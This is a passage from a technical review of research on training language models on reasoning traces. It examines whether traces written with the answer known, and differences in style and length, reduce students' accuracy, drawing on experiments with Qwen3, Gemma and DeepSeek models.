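| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 39 | 59 | 58 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 70 | 69 | 70 | 69 |

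The Gemma and Llama students improved more when trained on attempts, even those with wrong answers, than on correct human solutions. As in Du and colleagues' experiment, students trained on the human solutions mostly did about as well as they would have with a few examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B was already strong on both tests and gained little from any of the texts.

Comparing training runs at their best points favors runs whose accuracy fluctuates. Averaged over the whole run, Llama scored 15 percent on MATH with the wrong-answer attempts and 17 percent with the human solutions, the reverse of the order at the best points. On GSM8K the order stays the same, with averages of 49 percent for the wrong-answer attempts and 25 percent for the human solutions.

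A model can learn from attempts with wrong answers because most of their steps may be sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's attempts with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. The reasoning was wrong in four of ten attempts with right answers. One problem asks how many programs of four courses a student can choose from six if English and at least one of two mathematics courses are compulsory. One attempt reached the correct total of 9 by counting the same three programs three times. Another split the problem into the correct cases but miscounted two of them and got 15.

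Correctness still matters, especially on harder tasks. In Countdown, where the model must use arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target, the Gemma student reached 36 percent when trained on attempts with right answers and 16 percent when trained on attempts with wrong answers.

### Distance from the model's own way of writing

Gemma's attempts are answer-blind, so these results might seem to show the harm of knowing the answer. Chandra and colleagues propose another cause, which is that human solutions are further from what the student would write itself. Researchers often measure this distance by *perplexity*. For a text r of n tokens and a question x, it is

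PPL(r | x) = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁))

where p is the student's probability for the token that comes next. A perplexity of 4 means that the student is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The sum is the same one that fine-tuning reduces, so a text with high perplexity gives the student more to change. If much of the surprise comes from notation and phrasing, much of the training goes into those. The student may then also have to reason in a style in which it has had little practice.

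*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) found that, for two student models, answers written by language models had lower perplexity than human-written ones, even when the answers came from a model other than the student. In Chandra and colleagues' experiment, Gemma-2-2B's average loss per token at the start of training was 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.57 on model attempts.

To test the explanation, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions, keeping them correct and adding no details. On MATH, training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised accuracy from 17 to 20 percent for Gemma-2-2B and from 30 to 37 percent for Gemma-2-9B. On a test of short Python programs, three student models improved by 5 to 18 points.

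This is direct evidence for style as a rival explanation. The paraphraser worked from a complete solution, so the paraphrases were written with the answer known, just like the originals, and only the wording changed. The larger student did even better with the paraphrases than with Gemma's correct attempts, which gave 34 percent. If knowing the answer were the main problem with the human solutions, Gemma's attempts, which were written without it, should have given better results than the paraphrases.

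The evidence has weaknesses. The smaller student solved only 15 more of 500 problems. Paraphrasing lowered perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, or about 3 percent, so either a small change in distance has a large effect or perplexity doesn't capture most of what changed. In Chandra and colleagues' printed example, the paraphrase ends with a line that begins "Final Answer: The final answer is", as specified in the prompt, but the human solution does not. Some of the benefit could therefore come from learning the expected format.

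*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives a sense of how much of the gap between human and model-written solutions might be due to wording. A Mistral model scored 44.3 percent on GSM8K after training on human solutions, 49.7 percent after training on versions that a model had rewritten in its own words, and 61.7 percent after training on solutions by GPT-4. Rewriting therefore closed about a third of the gap. It didn't help on the Python test, where the score was 30.3 percent with the original human solutions and 29.7 percent with the rewritten ones.

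Other studies find the same problem with model-written texts. According to *Hint Tuning* (2026), models learned more from their own traces than from those of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, which uses different notation and a different level of detail. *Weasel* (2026), which trains models to operate websites, reports that fine-tuning a reasoning model on traces from another model or from annotators sometimes made it worse. Its remedy is to replace those traces with answer-conditioned rationales, which the model writes in its own style after seeing the expert's action.

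Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar with olympiad mathematics in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model either on human solutions or on its own reasoning, some of which it wrote after seeing part of a human solution. Training on the human solutions gave substantially lower accuracy, both immediately and after further training. The comparison did not hold knowledge of the answer constant, because the model saw only part of each human solution and also trained on attempts it had made without help.

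Solutions close to a model's own style don't always make good training data. Chandra and colleagues also had Gemma write deliberately absurd solutions, including one that multiplies a ratio of lemons to lemonade by the square root of 24. These had about the same starting loss as its sound attempts, but training on them alone lowered Gemma-2-2B's MATH score to 8 percent. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's solutions are presumably closer in style to Du and colleagues' student model than any volunteer's, but training on them didn't produce a reasoning model.

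Style and knowledge of the answer are also hard to tell apart by perplexity, because both make a text harder for the student to predict. The total surprise splits into two parts:

−log p(r | x) = −log p(r | x, a) + [log p(r | x, a) − log p(r | x)]

The first term on the right is the surprise that remains when the student can see the answer a, including any due to differences of style. The bracketed term is how much seeing the answer reduces the surprise, which is close to what Peng and colleagues measure. Chandra and colleagues report only totals, so their higher loss on human solutions could come from either term. Even this split would not capture everything the author learned by solving the problem, because the author knows the route as well as the answer. For example, a student could not infer from the minimum of 8 that it should subtract 2ab.

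### Explanations that people prefer to read

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, used four sets of reasoning texts, one of which a model wrote explicitly as after-the-fact explanations. Each question listed dated facts about a person and asked which events overlapped in time. The first set consisted of DeepSeek-R1's traces for questions it had answered correctly. For the second, they showed GPT-4o-mini the question, the trace and the answer, told it that it had answered correctly, and asked it to explain the reasoning clearly and concisely. For the third, GPT-4o-mini summarized the traces in under 100 words. The fourth came from a program that extracts the relevant facts.

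R1's own traces gave the highest accuracy in all four student models except Qwen3-8B. The students ranged from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The program's traces were always correct but did worse than the explanations and summaries.

A hundred people then rated the texts, with 25 rating each kind. R1's traces got the lowest ratings, about 3.4 out of 5 on average across questions about clarity and support. The explanations got about 4.3, the summaries about 4.5 and the program's traces about 4.8. Readers of R1's traces also reported more effort and frustration.

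The explanations were easier to read, but the students generally learned less from them. That fits the idea that explaining an answer afterwards removes something useful, but the explanations also had a different author and style, and they condensed the original. Style could matter, since the program's traces were the furthest from ordinary prose and did worst.

The ratings also illustrate Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by appearance. The questionnaire measured faithfulness by whether the reasoning had major gaps and whether it agreed with the given facts. The explanations scored nearly a point higher on both than the text R1 wrote before answering.

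### Why developers turned to reinforcement learning

Developers of reasoning models have given reasons for relying less on human-written rationales. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, such as reaching a correct final answer. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, states that o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when one fails. The announcement compares o1 with an earlier model, but not with one trained on human-written rationales.

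Three weeks later, in OpenAI's recorded talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI researcher Giambattista Parascandolo said more specifically that robust examples of a thought process are hard to find because "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere". The hope was therefore that a model could develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek similarly argues that the key is "not in large-scale human annotation" but in hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. For tasks without a reliable check, the company still had people create training data.

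These statements don't address whether knowing the answer harms a text. Parascandolo argues that most of the useful text doesn't exist, which would be true even if finished solutions were harmless. Reinforcement learning also avoids the problem, because the model writes every attempt from the question alone and in its own style.

### Author, style, length and knowledge of the answer

The comparisons change several things at once.

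| Texts compared | Author | Style | Length | Who knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' drafts and QwQ traces | Different | Different | Similar | Volunteers, at least from the second draft |
| Volunteers' fourth draft and its edited versions | Edited by a model | Different | Shorter after editing | Both |
| MATH solutions and their paraphrases | Edited by a model | Different | Probably similar | Both |
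| MATH solutions and Gemma's attempts | Different | Different | Not matched | Probably only the human authors |
| R1's traces and GPT-4o-mini's explanations | Different | Different | Not matched | Only GPT-4o-mini |

In comparisons where both writers knew the answer, having a model edit the solutions raised accuracy. When only one writer knew the answer, the solutions also differed in who wrote them and in style. The writers differed in ability too, since QwQ was better at these problems than the model that wrote the non-reasoning solutions, and may have been better than some volunteers.

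Texts by people still looking for the answer would help. Think-aloud studies had stayed small because transcription and coding were done by hand, so Wurgaft and colleagues developed automatic methods for both. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, each of the 30 problems has 27 to 62 transcripts. An experimenter could record experts as they solve competition problems, have the same experts write up their solutions, and fine-tune one model on each set. Paraphrasing both sets with the same model would reduce the difference in style. The comparison is easier with model-written texts, and Lee and colleagues made it by having the same model write traces with the answer shown and with it hidden.

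## A controlled experiment: the same model with the answer shown or hidden

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on traces it had written with the gold answer in its prompt, and another copy on traces it had written without the answer. The problems and training settings were the same for both copies, so any consistent difference between them comes from the prompts.

### Two prompts for 935 problems

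The model was Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba. The answer-blind prompt was the usual instruction to solve the problem. The answer-conditioned prompt added the gold answer and asked for a reasoning trace that arrives at it. For each prompt, Lee and colleagues sampled two traces per problem and kept the first one that ended in the correct answer. They used only the 935 problems with a correct trace under both prompts, so each student trained on 935 correct traces.

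Each student trained on its traces once, in batches of 48, for only about 20 parameter updates. The main results are averages over three training runs that differ only in their random choices.

The main experiment included only problems that Qwen3-8B could solve without seeing the answer. Developers usually show a model the answer only after it has failed, so the experiment isolates the effect of the prompt but doesn't reproduce the usual practice.

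The table gives percent accuracy. MATH-500 is a set of 500 test problems from MATH, Minerva has graduate-level science and mathematics problems, and the AIME row covers the 60 problems from two years of that competition. The *penalty* is the answer-blind student's accuracy minus the answer-conditioned student's, in percentage points. (It comes from unrounded scores, so here and below it can differ by 0.1 from what the columns give.)

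| Test | Answer-blind student | Answer-conditioned student | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 percent on MATH-500. Answer-blind training therefore left that score about the same, while answer-conditioned training damaged an ability the model already had. The MATH-500 penalty was similar in all three runs, at 15.6, 16.6 and 16.4 points. The AIME penalty was at least 26.7 points in every run, though AIME is a small test.

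The penalty generally grew with difficulty. MATH-500 problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5. The two students did equally well at level 1, but the penalty was 14.1 points at level 2 and 21.4 at level 4. However, the penalty was slightly smaller at level 5 than at level 4, and it was smaller on Minerva than on MATH-500 even though Minerva was the hardest test for both students.

### Length and errors as other explanations

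The answer-conditioned traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so their length, rather than the writer's knowledge of the answer, might have hurt the student. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, keeping the correct answer, and trained another student on the shortened traces. It scored 95.0 percent on MATH-500, so length can't explain why training on answer-conditioned traces gave worse results.

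The cuts may have removed little that mattered. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) located the point where reasoning models first propose an answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 2,522 tokens before that point and 2,345 after it. Across eight models, more than 90 percent of the later re-examinations left the answer unchanged. The typical answer-blind trace in the experiment had about 25,000 characters, so cutting 5,800 from the end would often have removed only repeated checking. The control shows that a student can do without some of that checking, but not what would happen if the derivation were shorter.

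The answer-conditioned traces may also have contained more mistakes. Lee and colleagues filtered traces by their final answers and don't report checking the individual steps. According to *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, models given a correct answer to explain often leave out key facts or follow a faulty path, even on questions they can answer unaided. That study used questions that require combining several facts, not mathematics, but similar faults could explain part of the penalty here.

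### How the student goes wrong

The answer-conditioned student wrote about 29 percent more on MATH-500 than the answer-blind student, although its training traces were shorter. A student that guesses an answer and then defends it would be expected to write short, confident solutions instead. In the run with the most detailed results, the answer-conditioned student gave no usable answer within the 32,768-token limit on 7.4 percent of the problems, compared with 0.4 percent for the answer-blind student. Unfinished solutions therefore explain at most 7.0 points of the 15.6-point accuracy gap in that run. On the problems both students answered, the answer-conditioned student was still 9.5 points less accurate.

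Both effects were larger in Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family. After answer-conditioned training, it gave no usable answer on 12.6 percent of the problems. On the problems that both versions answered, the answer-conditioned version scored 21.1 points lower.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a student trained on short traces by a writer who knew the answer never learns to derive an unknown answer, and so keeps writing without reaching a conclusion. Shortness alone can't be the reason, because the student trained on shortened answer-blind traces did well. The answer-conditioned traces may also have lacked expressions of doubt. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* reports that a visible solution tends to suppress them.

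### Reaching the answer or deriving it first

The answer-conditioned prompt showed the model the answer and told it to reach that answer. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed the instruction. The baseline is again the answer-blind student, which scored 95.1 percent on MATH-500.

| Instruction, with the answer visible | Accuracy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the given answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
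| Derive from scratch, reveal the answer only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| Neutral wording, "final-check" | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Neutral wording, "out-of-band" | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Telling the model to do its own derivation first recovered nearly three-quarters of the loss, and neutral wording recovered almost all of it. Most of the harm therefore came from the instruction to reach the answer, and seeing the answer did little harm by itself. Judging by their names, one neutral condition used the answer as a final check and the other kept it separate from the task.

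Seeing the answer may by itself lower scores slightly more than the table shows. The students in the neutral conditions trained with a memory-saving technique, and an answer-blind student trained the same way scored 96.2 percent in a single run. The neutral conditions scored 2.5 and 1.9 points below that, which are still far smaller drops than 16.2 points.

Peng and colleagues also found slightly worse results with neutral wording, in a different setting. They gave a model a request and a finished response and asked it for reasoning that connects the two. Students trained on this reasoning scored 44.0 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, compared with 45.2 for students trained on ordinary answer-blind reasoning. With a different teacher, the scores were 35.4 and 37.8.

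Their results also suggest that telling a model to hold the answer back is not enough. Compared with the neutral prompt, telling the model not to reveal the response until the end made its reasoning share slightly fewer words with the response. But seeing the response reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word by more than before. Peng and colleagues think that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid mentioning it. The "derive from scratch" prompt told the model both to hold the answer back and to work the problem out, and the second instruction may be what helped.

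Developers use both kinds of wording. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gives GPT-5-mini a question with its correct answer and asks for the steps that "explain how to arrive at the answer". In one prompt, *Beyond the Answer* (2026) has a teacher model correct a student's failed attempt. The prompt includes the right answer but calls it "a checking hint, not evidence", and tells the teacher not to invent facts to justify it. If the instruction test's result holds for these tasks, the second prompt should produce better training texts.

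Researchers usually ask human annotators, including the writers of e-SNLI and CoS-E, to explain why a given answer is right. If people respond to instructions as Qwen3-8B did, this request does more harm than seeing the answer. In that case, researchers could keep showing annotators the answer, as long as they asked them to work the question out first and use the answer only as a check. GSM8K's writers were asked to explain their work, which is already closer to this approach.

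Lee and colleagues did not test this on people, and it may not carry over directly, for two reasons. Asking Qwen3-8B to reach an answer made it write long traces, often with the answer near the start, whereas many crowd workers wrote a single sentence. e-SNLI and CoS-E also involve choosing among a few options, and Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests.

### Traces that state the answer early

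The prompt to derive first lowered the answer-first rate of the traces from 47.4 to 36.0 percent, still above the 26.6 percent for the answer-blind traces. Lee and colleagues then tested whether the early answers caused the harm.

They split the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer in the first fifth and 497 that stated it later or not at all, and trained a student on each group. The two groups cover different problems, and one set might make better training material than the other, so they trained two more students on the answer-blind traces for the same problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in one run.

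| Problems | Answer-blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 438 with an early answer in the answer-conditioned trace | 94.0 | 64.2 | 29.8 |
| The other 497 | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |

The penalty was 21.2 points larger for the early traces in this run, and 16.9 points larger on average over three runs. The early traces therefore caused most of the harm, but the others caused some too. The division doesn't depend much on the cutoff. The share of early traces would be 43.4 percent with a cutoff at a tenth of the reasoning and 49.6 percent with one at three-tenths, instead of 46.8 percent.

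Next they deleted the line where the answer first appears from each of the 438 early traces. This line had a median length of 302 characters, or about 1.4 percent of the trace. A student trained on the remaining text scored 88.8 percent, higher than the student trained on the 497 late traces. This recovered 24.6 points of the 29.8-point gap, or 83 percent. Most of each early trace was apparently usable once that line was gone, even though the model had written all of it with the answer in view.

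Lee and colleagues conclude that stating the answer early is the main cause of the harm, but one of their control groups shows that it isn't harmful in every case. On the 438 problems where the answer-conditioned traces stated the answer early, 48.9 percent of the answer-blind traces did too. That is slightly higher than the rate in the full answer-conditioned set, yet the student trained on these answer-blind traces scored 94.0 percent.

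The difference may lie in what comes before the answer. The answer appeared within the first 5 percent of the reasoning, where there is little room for a derivation, in 41.9 percent of the answer-conditioned traces but only 13.3 percent of the answer-blind ones. An answer-blind trace may mention the answer early because the problem was easy or because an intermediate step produced the same number, and a student can learn to reason in either way on a new problem. But if the deleted lines mostly repeated an answer from the prompt, they taught the student to start from an answer it wouldn't be given.

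### Predicting the penalty for other models

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven more reasoning models, each trained on its own traces. Before training, they measured how much the answer-first rate rose when the model could see the answer:

ΔAFR = AFR(answer-conditioned traces) − AFR(answer-blind traces).

For four of the models, they used this rise to predict the penalty before evaluating the trained students. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with ΔAFR and the penalties in percentage points.

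| Model | ΔAFR | Before training | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Penalty | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 | – |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
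| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 | – |

The penalties ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points and had a correlation of 0.96 with ΔAFR. More accurate models also tended to lose more, but the relation to ΔAFR stayed strong after adjusting for accuracy before training. All four predictions were somewhat low but within the expected error of about 9 points. The correlation is based on only eight models, and its uncertainty range is 0.79 to 0.99.

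They also tried a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, but left it out. It had the largest ΔAFR, 45.5 points, for which the relation would predict a penalty of 47.4. But both of its students scored below 5 percent and rarely finished a solution, even the one trained on answer-blind traces, so the comparison was meaningless. There is therefore no evidence that the relation holds for models that react this strongly to a visible answer.

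As predicted earlier, answer-conditioned texts helped a weak model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, although answer-blind traces helped it more. The prediction failed for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which started from a similar accuracy and lost at least 12 points with either kind of trace. Training a model on its own correct work can therefore lower its accuracy, even if it never saw the answers.

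### Other teachers and the usual practice

In these comparisons, each model learned from its own traces. To test whether the harm depends on this, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on traces from two unrelated models. The penalty on MATH-500 was 14.8 points with traces from Llama-Nemotron-8B and 10.2 points with traces from GLM-Z1-9B. When they trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on Qwen3-8B's traces, the average penalty was 6.9 points, but the individual penalties in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0, so the average is unreliable.

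They also tested the usual practice of showing the answer only for problems the model has failed. For Qwen3-8B, these additional traces made up 45.8 percent of the combined training set and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 95.2 to 91.2 percent. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they made up 27.6 percent of the set and lowered accuracy from 92.2 to 90.7 percent. These drops are much smaller than in the main experiment, perhaps because the student also learns something from the harder problems.

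In *Stepwise-Querying*, Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) used the method as a baseline with two newer teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. They trained two students, both much weaker than Qwen3-8B, and tested them on mathematics and programming. Students trained with the baseline scored lower than students trained on the teacher's ordinary traces in 14 of 16 comparisons, but higher than they had before training in all 16. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.9 percent on MATH-500 before training, 72.3 percent after training with the baseline and 75.3 percent after training on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ordinary traces.

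These figures are hard to interpret, because the method includes both answer-blind and answer-conditioned traces and Yu and colleagues don't say which they used. In a clearer comparison of theirs, students trained on a teacher's explanations of an answer did worse than students trained on its ordinary traces in all 16 cases, by 0.6 to 6.4 points, but better than the untrained students. The ranking was the same for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

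### Programming and multiple-choice tests

For programming, Lee and colleagues used short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. The known answer was a complete reference program, so the writer could see much more than a final number. They kept 379 tasks for which Qwen3-8B wrote a program that passed all the tests both when it saw the reference program and when it didn't. On MBPP+, a version of the benchmark with more thorough tests, the answer-blind student solved 68.3 percent of the tasks and the answer-conditioned student 58.8 percent. The gap ranged from 5.3 to 11.9 points across the three runs. On HumanEval+, another set of Python tasks, the gap was 9.2 points, but that result is less certain statistically.

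The writer relied on the reference program much as it did on a numerical answer. In 13.0 percent of the answer-conditioned traces, the first fifth of the reasoning copied a fragment of the program word for word, while 1.3 percent of the answer-blind traces matched a fragment by chance. Shortening the answer-blind traces again did no harm, with a score of 70.7 percent compared with 70.8 percent for the full traces in the same two runs.

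The penalty disappeared on multiple-choice tests. The answer-blind student scored 37.6 percent on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and the answer-conditioned student scored 40.2 percent. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 54.8 and 54.0 percent, respectively. Chance could explain both differences. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the harm affects only tasks where the model must derive an answer rather than select one.

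The scores suggest another reading. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA-Diamond as 62.0 percent when it reasons before answering and 39.3 percent when it doesn't. In the experiment, it scored only 41.9 percent before any training. The mathematics results show no such discrepancy. The answer-blind student's 71.7 percent on AIME equals the average of the two figures Alibaba reports for the untrained model, 76.0 and 67.3.

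So the students may have answered the multiple-choice questions with little or no reasoning, or the scoring may have missed many correct answers. If the students hardly reasoned, damage to their reasoning couldn't have affected their scores, even though GPQA questions often require a derivation. A test with full reasoning might show a penalty.

### Whether the habit carries over

To test the habit claim, Lee and colleagues measured the answer-first rate in each student's solutions to MATH-500, using whatever final answer the student gave. The untrained model's rate was 38.7 percent, close to the answer-blind student's 36.5 percent and well below the answer-conditioned student's 48.7 percent. The two students' rates differed by 11.4 to 15.8 points in all three runs.

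The students failed on different problems, so problem difficulty could distort this comparison. On the 387 problems that both students and the untrained model solved, the rates were 45.2 percent for the answer-conditioned student and 35.8 percent for the answer-blind one, so the difference shrank only to 9.4 points.

The length of the solutions matters more. The answer-first rate depends on how far through a solution the answer first appears, as a percentage of its length, so a student can raise its rate just by writing more after it states the answer. The answer-conditioned student did write more, averaging 17,882 characters per solution compared with 13,884 for the answer-blind student. If both first stated the answer after 3,000 characters, it would appear 16.8 percent of the way through the answer-conditioned student's average solution, which counts as early, and 21.6 percent of the way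 through the answer-blind student's, which doesn't.

When Lee and colleagues counted position in characters, the difference on the problems that all the students solved fell to between 2.3 and 4.4 points, depending on the cutoff. Most of the students' apparent habit of stating the answer early on these problems could therefore come from longer solutions. In the training traces, by contrast, the difference was just as clear in characters, so the students learned only a weak version of the habit. The answer appeared within the first 1,000 characters in 42.0 percent of the answer-conditioned traces and 12.2 percent of the answer-blind ones.

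The answer-conditioned student may be more likely to state its answer early when that answer is wrong. It gave its final answer within the first fifth of the solution in 74.2 percent of its 62 wrong solutions, compared with 44.7 percent of its correct ones. This is consistent with the student guessing and then justifying the guess. But Lee and colleagues don't give the rate for the answer-blind student, whose wrong answers might also appear early.

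### Why an early answer proves little about faithfulness

A model that states its answer early may have worked it out by then. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models propose their first answer sooner on easier problems and then spend much of the trace checking it. A trace like that can be an accurate record of a quick derivation and a long check.

The measure can also count a number that isn't yet an answer. Lee and colleagues recorded where the answer first appeared in the text, and an answer such as 2 will appear early in almost any calculation. On the problems that all the models solved, the answer first appeared a median of 28.7 percent of the way through the answer-blind student's traces. Kang and colleagues counted only lines that offer an answer to the question, and for the untrained model the first such line came, on average, about halfway through. The two figures are different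 kinds of average, but accidental matches could explain part of the gap.

Even truly post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, as the milk problem showed. The early answer is a sign of rationalization because it became much more common when the writer could see the answer, and because the traces that had it did the most damage. This is evidence about how the training texts were produced, but it doesn't establish why a student gave a particular answer to a new problem.

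Lanham and colleagues investigated that question in other models by inserting mistakes into traces or rewording them and checking whether the answer changed, but the controlled experiment did not include such a test of the students. The position of the answer could distort the results of that test too. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) examines tests that corrupt the later steps of a trace and measure how much accuracy falls. With GSM8K traces and a Qwen 2.5 model, removing only the final statement of the answer made the drop in accuracy about 19 times smaller, so the tests had mostly been measuring where the answer appeared. The two students tend to put their answers in different places, so a comparison of their faithfulness would first have to remove or align those statements.

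## How knowing the answer removes search and doubt from a trace

A writer who already has the solution has little reason to try other approaches or question a step. The trace will then lack search and doubt even if it keeps the answer for the end, and a student model trained on it may stop searching and doubting too. Jeonghye Kim, Xufang Luo and colleagues tested this in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* by changing how much of a solution a model could see as it wrote.

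### From no help to a complete solution

The test used 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in one to four of eight attempts. In the first condition, the model got only the problem. In the second, its prompt also contained a reasoning model's complete correct solution, including the thinking before the final write-up. The third condition kept the write-up, about 640 tokens, and dropped the thinking. In the fourth, Kim and colleagues replaced the complete solution with a trace that the model had written while it could see that solution.

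They counted ten words that commonly express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

| Added to the problem | Correct (%) | Tokens per trace | Words of doubt per trace | Words of doubt per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up only | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
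| Trace written with the complete solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Complete solution, with its thinking | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When the complete solution was visible, the traces were a seventh as long and contained a twentieth as many words expressing doubt, so doubt also became less frequent per word.

One problem asks for the number of ways to place eight rooks on a nine-by-nine board so that none attacks another and all stand on the same color. Without the solution, the model considered two general counting methods, wrote that it didn't know the formula, and eventually found that the white squares can be treated as two separate boards, one five by five and one four by four. When given the solution, it stated this division immediately and did the arithmetic. Both traces reached the right answer, 40,320, and both opened with the same remark about needing to figure the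 problem out. The guided trace reads like a first attempt, but it doesn't explain how the model arrived at the division, just as the MATH solution doesn't explain why it adds 16.

Knowing the solution also changes the model's predictions, not only its wording. Kim and colleagues measured the entropy of these predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Average entropy was 43 percent lower when the model was given the solution. In traces written without the solution, words of doubt appeared where entropy was about 3.5 times the average, so they tend to mark places where the text could have gone several ways.

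### A short solution leaves most of the search in place

With only the write-up in its prompt, the model wrote 92 percent as much as it did without help and used 88 percent as many words of doubt. It also failed to give the right answer 22 percent of the time, although the prompt contained it, so it can't simply have copied.

Kim and colleagues explain the differences by how much the added text c reveals about an ideal response y* to the question x:

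I(y*; c | x) = H(y* | x) − H(y* | x, c)

Here H is uncertainty, and the formula gives how much c reduces it. The paper ranks the four conditions by this quantity without calculating it. Its argument shows that the complete solution reveals at least as much as either of the shorter texts, but the paper ranks the write-up below the other short text without proof. The model stopped searching when it was given the complete solution. The write-up contains the same final answer, so knowing the answer can't be what removed the search.

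An annotator who has only a label, or a line or two of solution, knows less about how to reach the answer than this model did. If people behaved like the model, having the answer would remove little search from what they write. But the model had learned to reason at length in writing, and its prompt told it to "Correctly solve the original question." Crowd workers have no such habit, and their instructions asked them to give a reason. Their explanations probably lack doubt mainly because nobody asked them to search. If so, hiding the answer from them would not restore much of it.

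Mathematicians who write up a problem they have solved are closer to the model with the complete solution, because they know the whole route.

### Fine-tuning on confident traces

To test whether the missing doubt matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 800 of its own correct traces. One copy was trained on unaided traces, which averaged about 12,000 tokens, and another on traces written while the model could see the complete solution, which averaged about 2,000. The table gives percent accuracy. AMC23 is an easier competition than AIME.

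| Training | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Unaided traces | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Solution-guided traces | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The guided traces were all correct, but training on them lowered the model's AMC23 score by more than a third and its AIME scores by well over half.

Length is a serious confound. Lee and colleagues found that shortening answer-blind traces did no harm, but they cut less than a quarter of a typical trace, whereas the guided traces in this experiment are about five-sixths shorter. A student that learns to finish in 2,000 tokens can do less computation before answering, whether or not it expresses doubt. The student trained on guided traces also had about 1.6 million tokens of training data instead of 9.6 million. A better comparison would use naturally short unaided traces for the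 same problems, but the model may rarely produce any for problems this hard.

### A teacher that corrects each word

Fine-tuning on guided traces makes the student imitate finished texts. In on-policy self-distillation, the student instead writes its own attempt, and a copy of the model that can see the solution corrects each word. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, based the method on the idea that explaining a given answer ("rationalization") is easier for a model than finding one.

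The copy, or teacher, writes nothing. It reads the problem x, the solution s and the student's text so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then lowers

L(θ) = E_{r ∼ p_θ(·|x)} Σₜ D( p_T(· | x, s, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) ‖ p_θ(· | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) )

where r is the student's attempt, p_θ gives the student's predictions, p_T gives the teacher's, and D measures how far apart they are. E stands for an average over attempts. Only the student's predictions change. For a token rₜ that the student wrote, the direction of the correction shows in the difference

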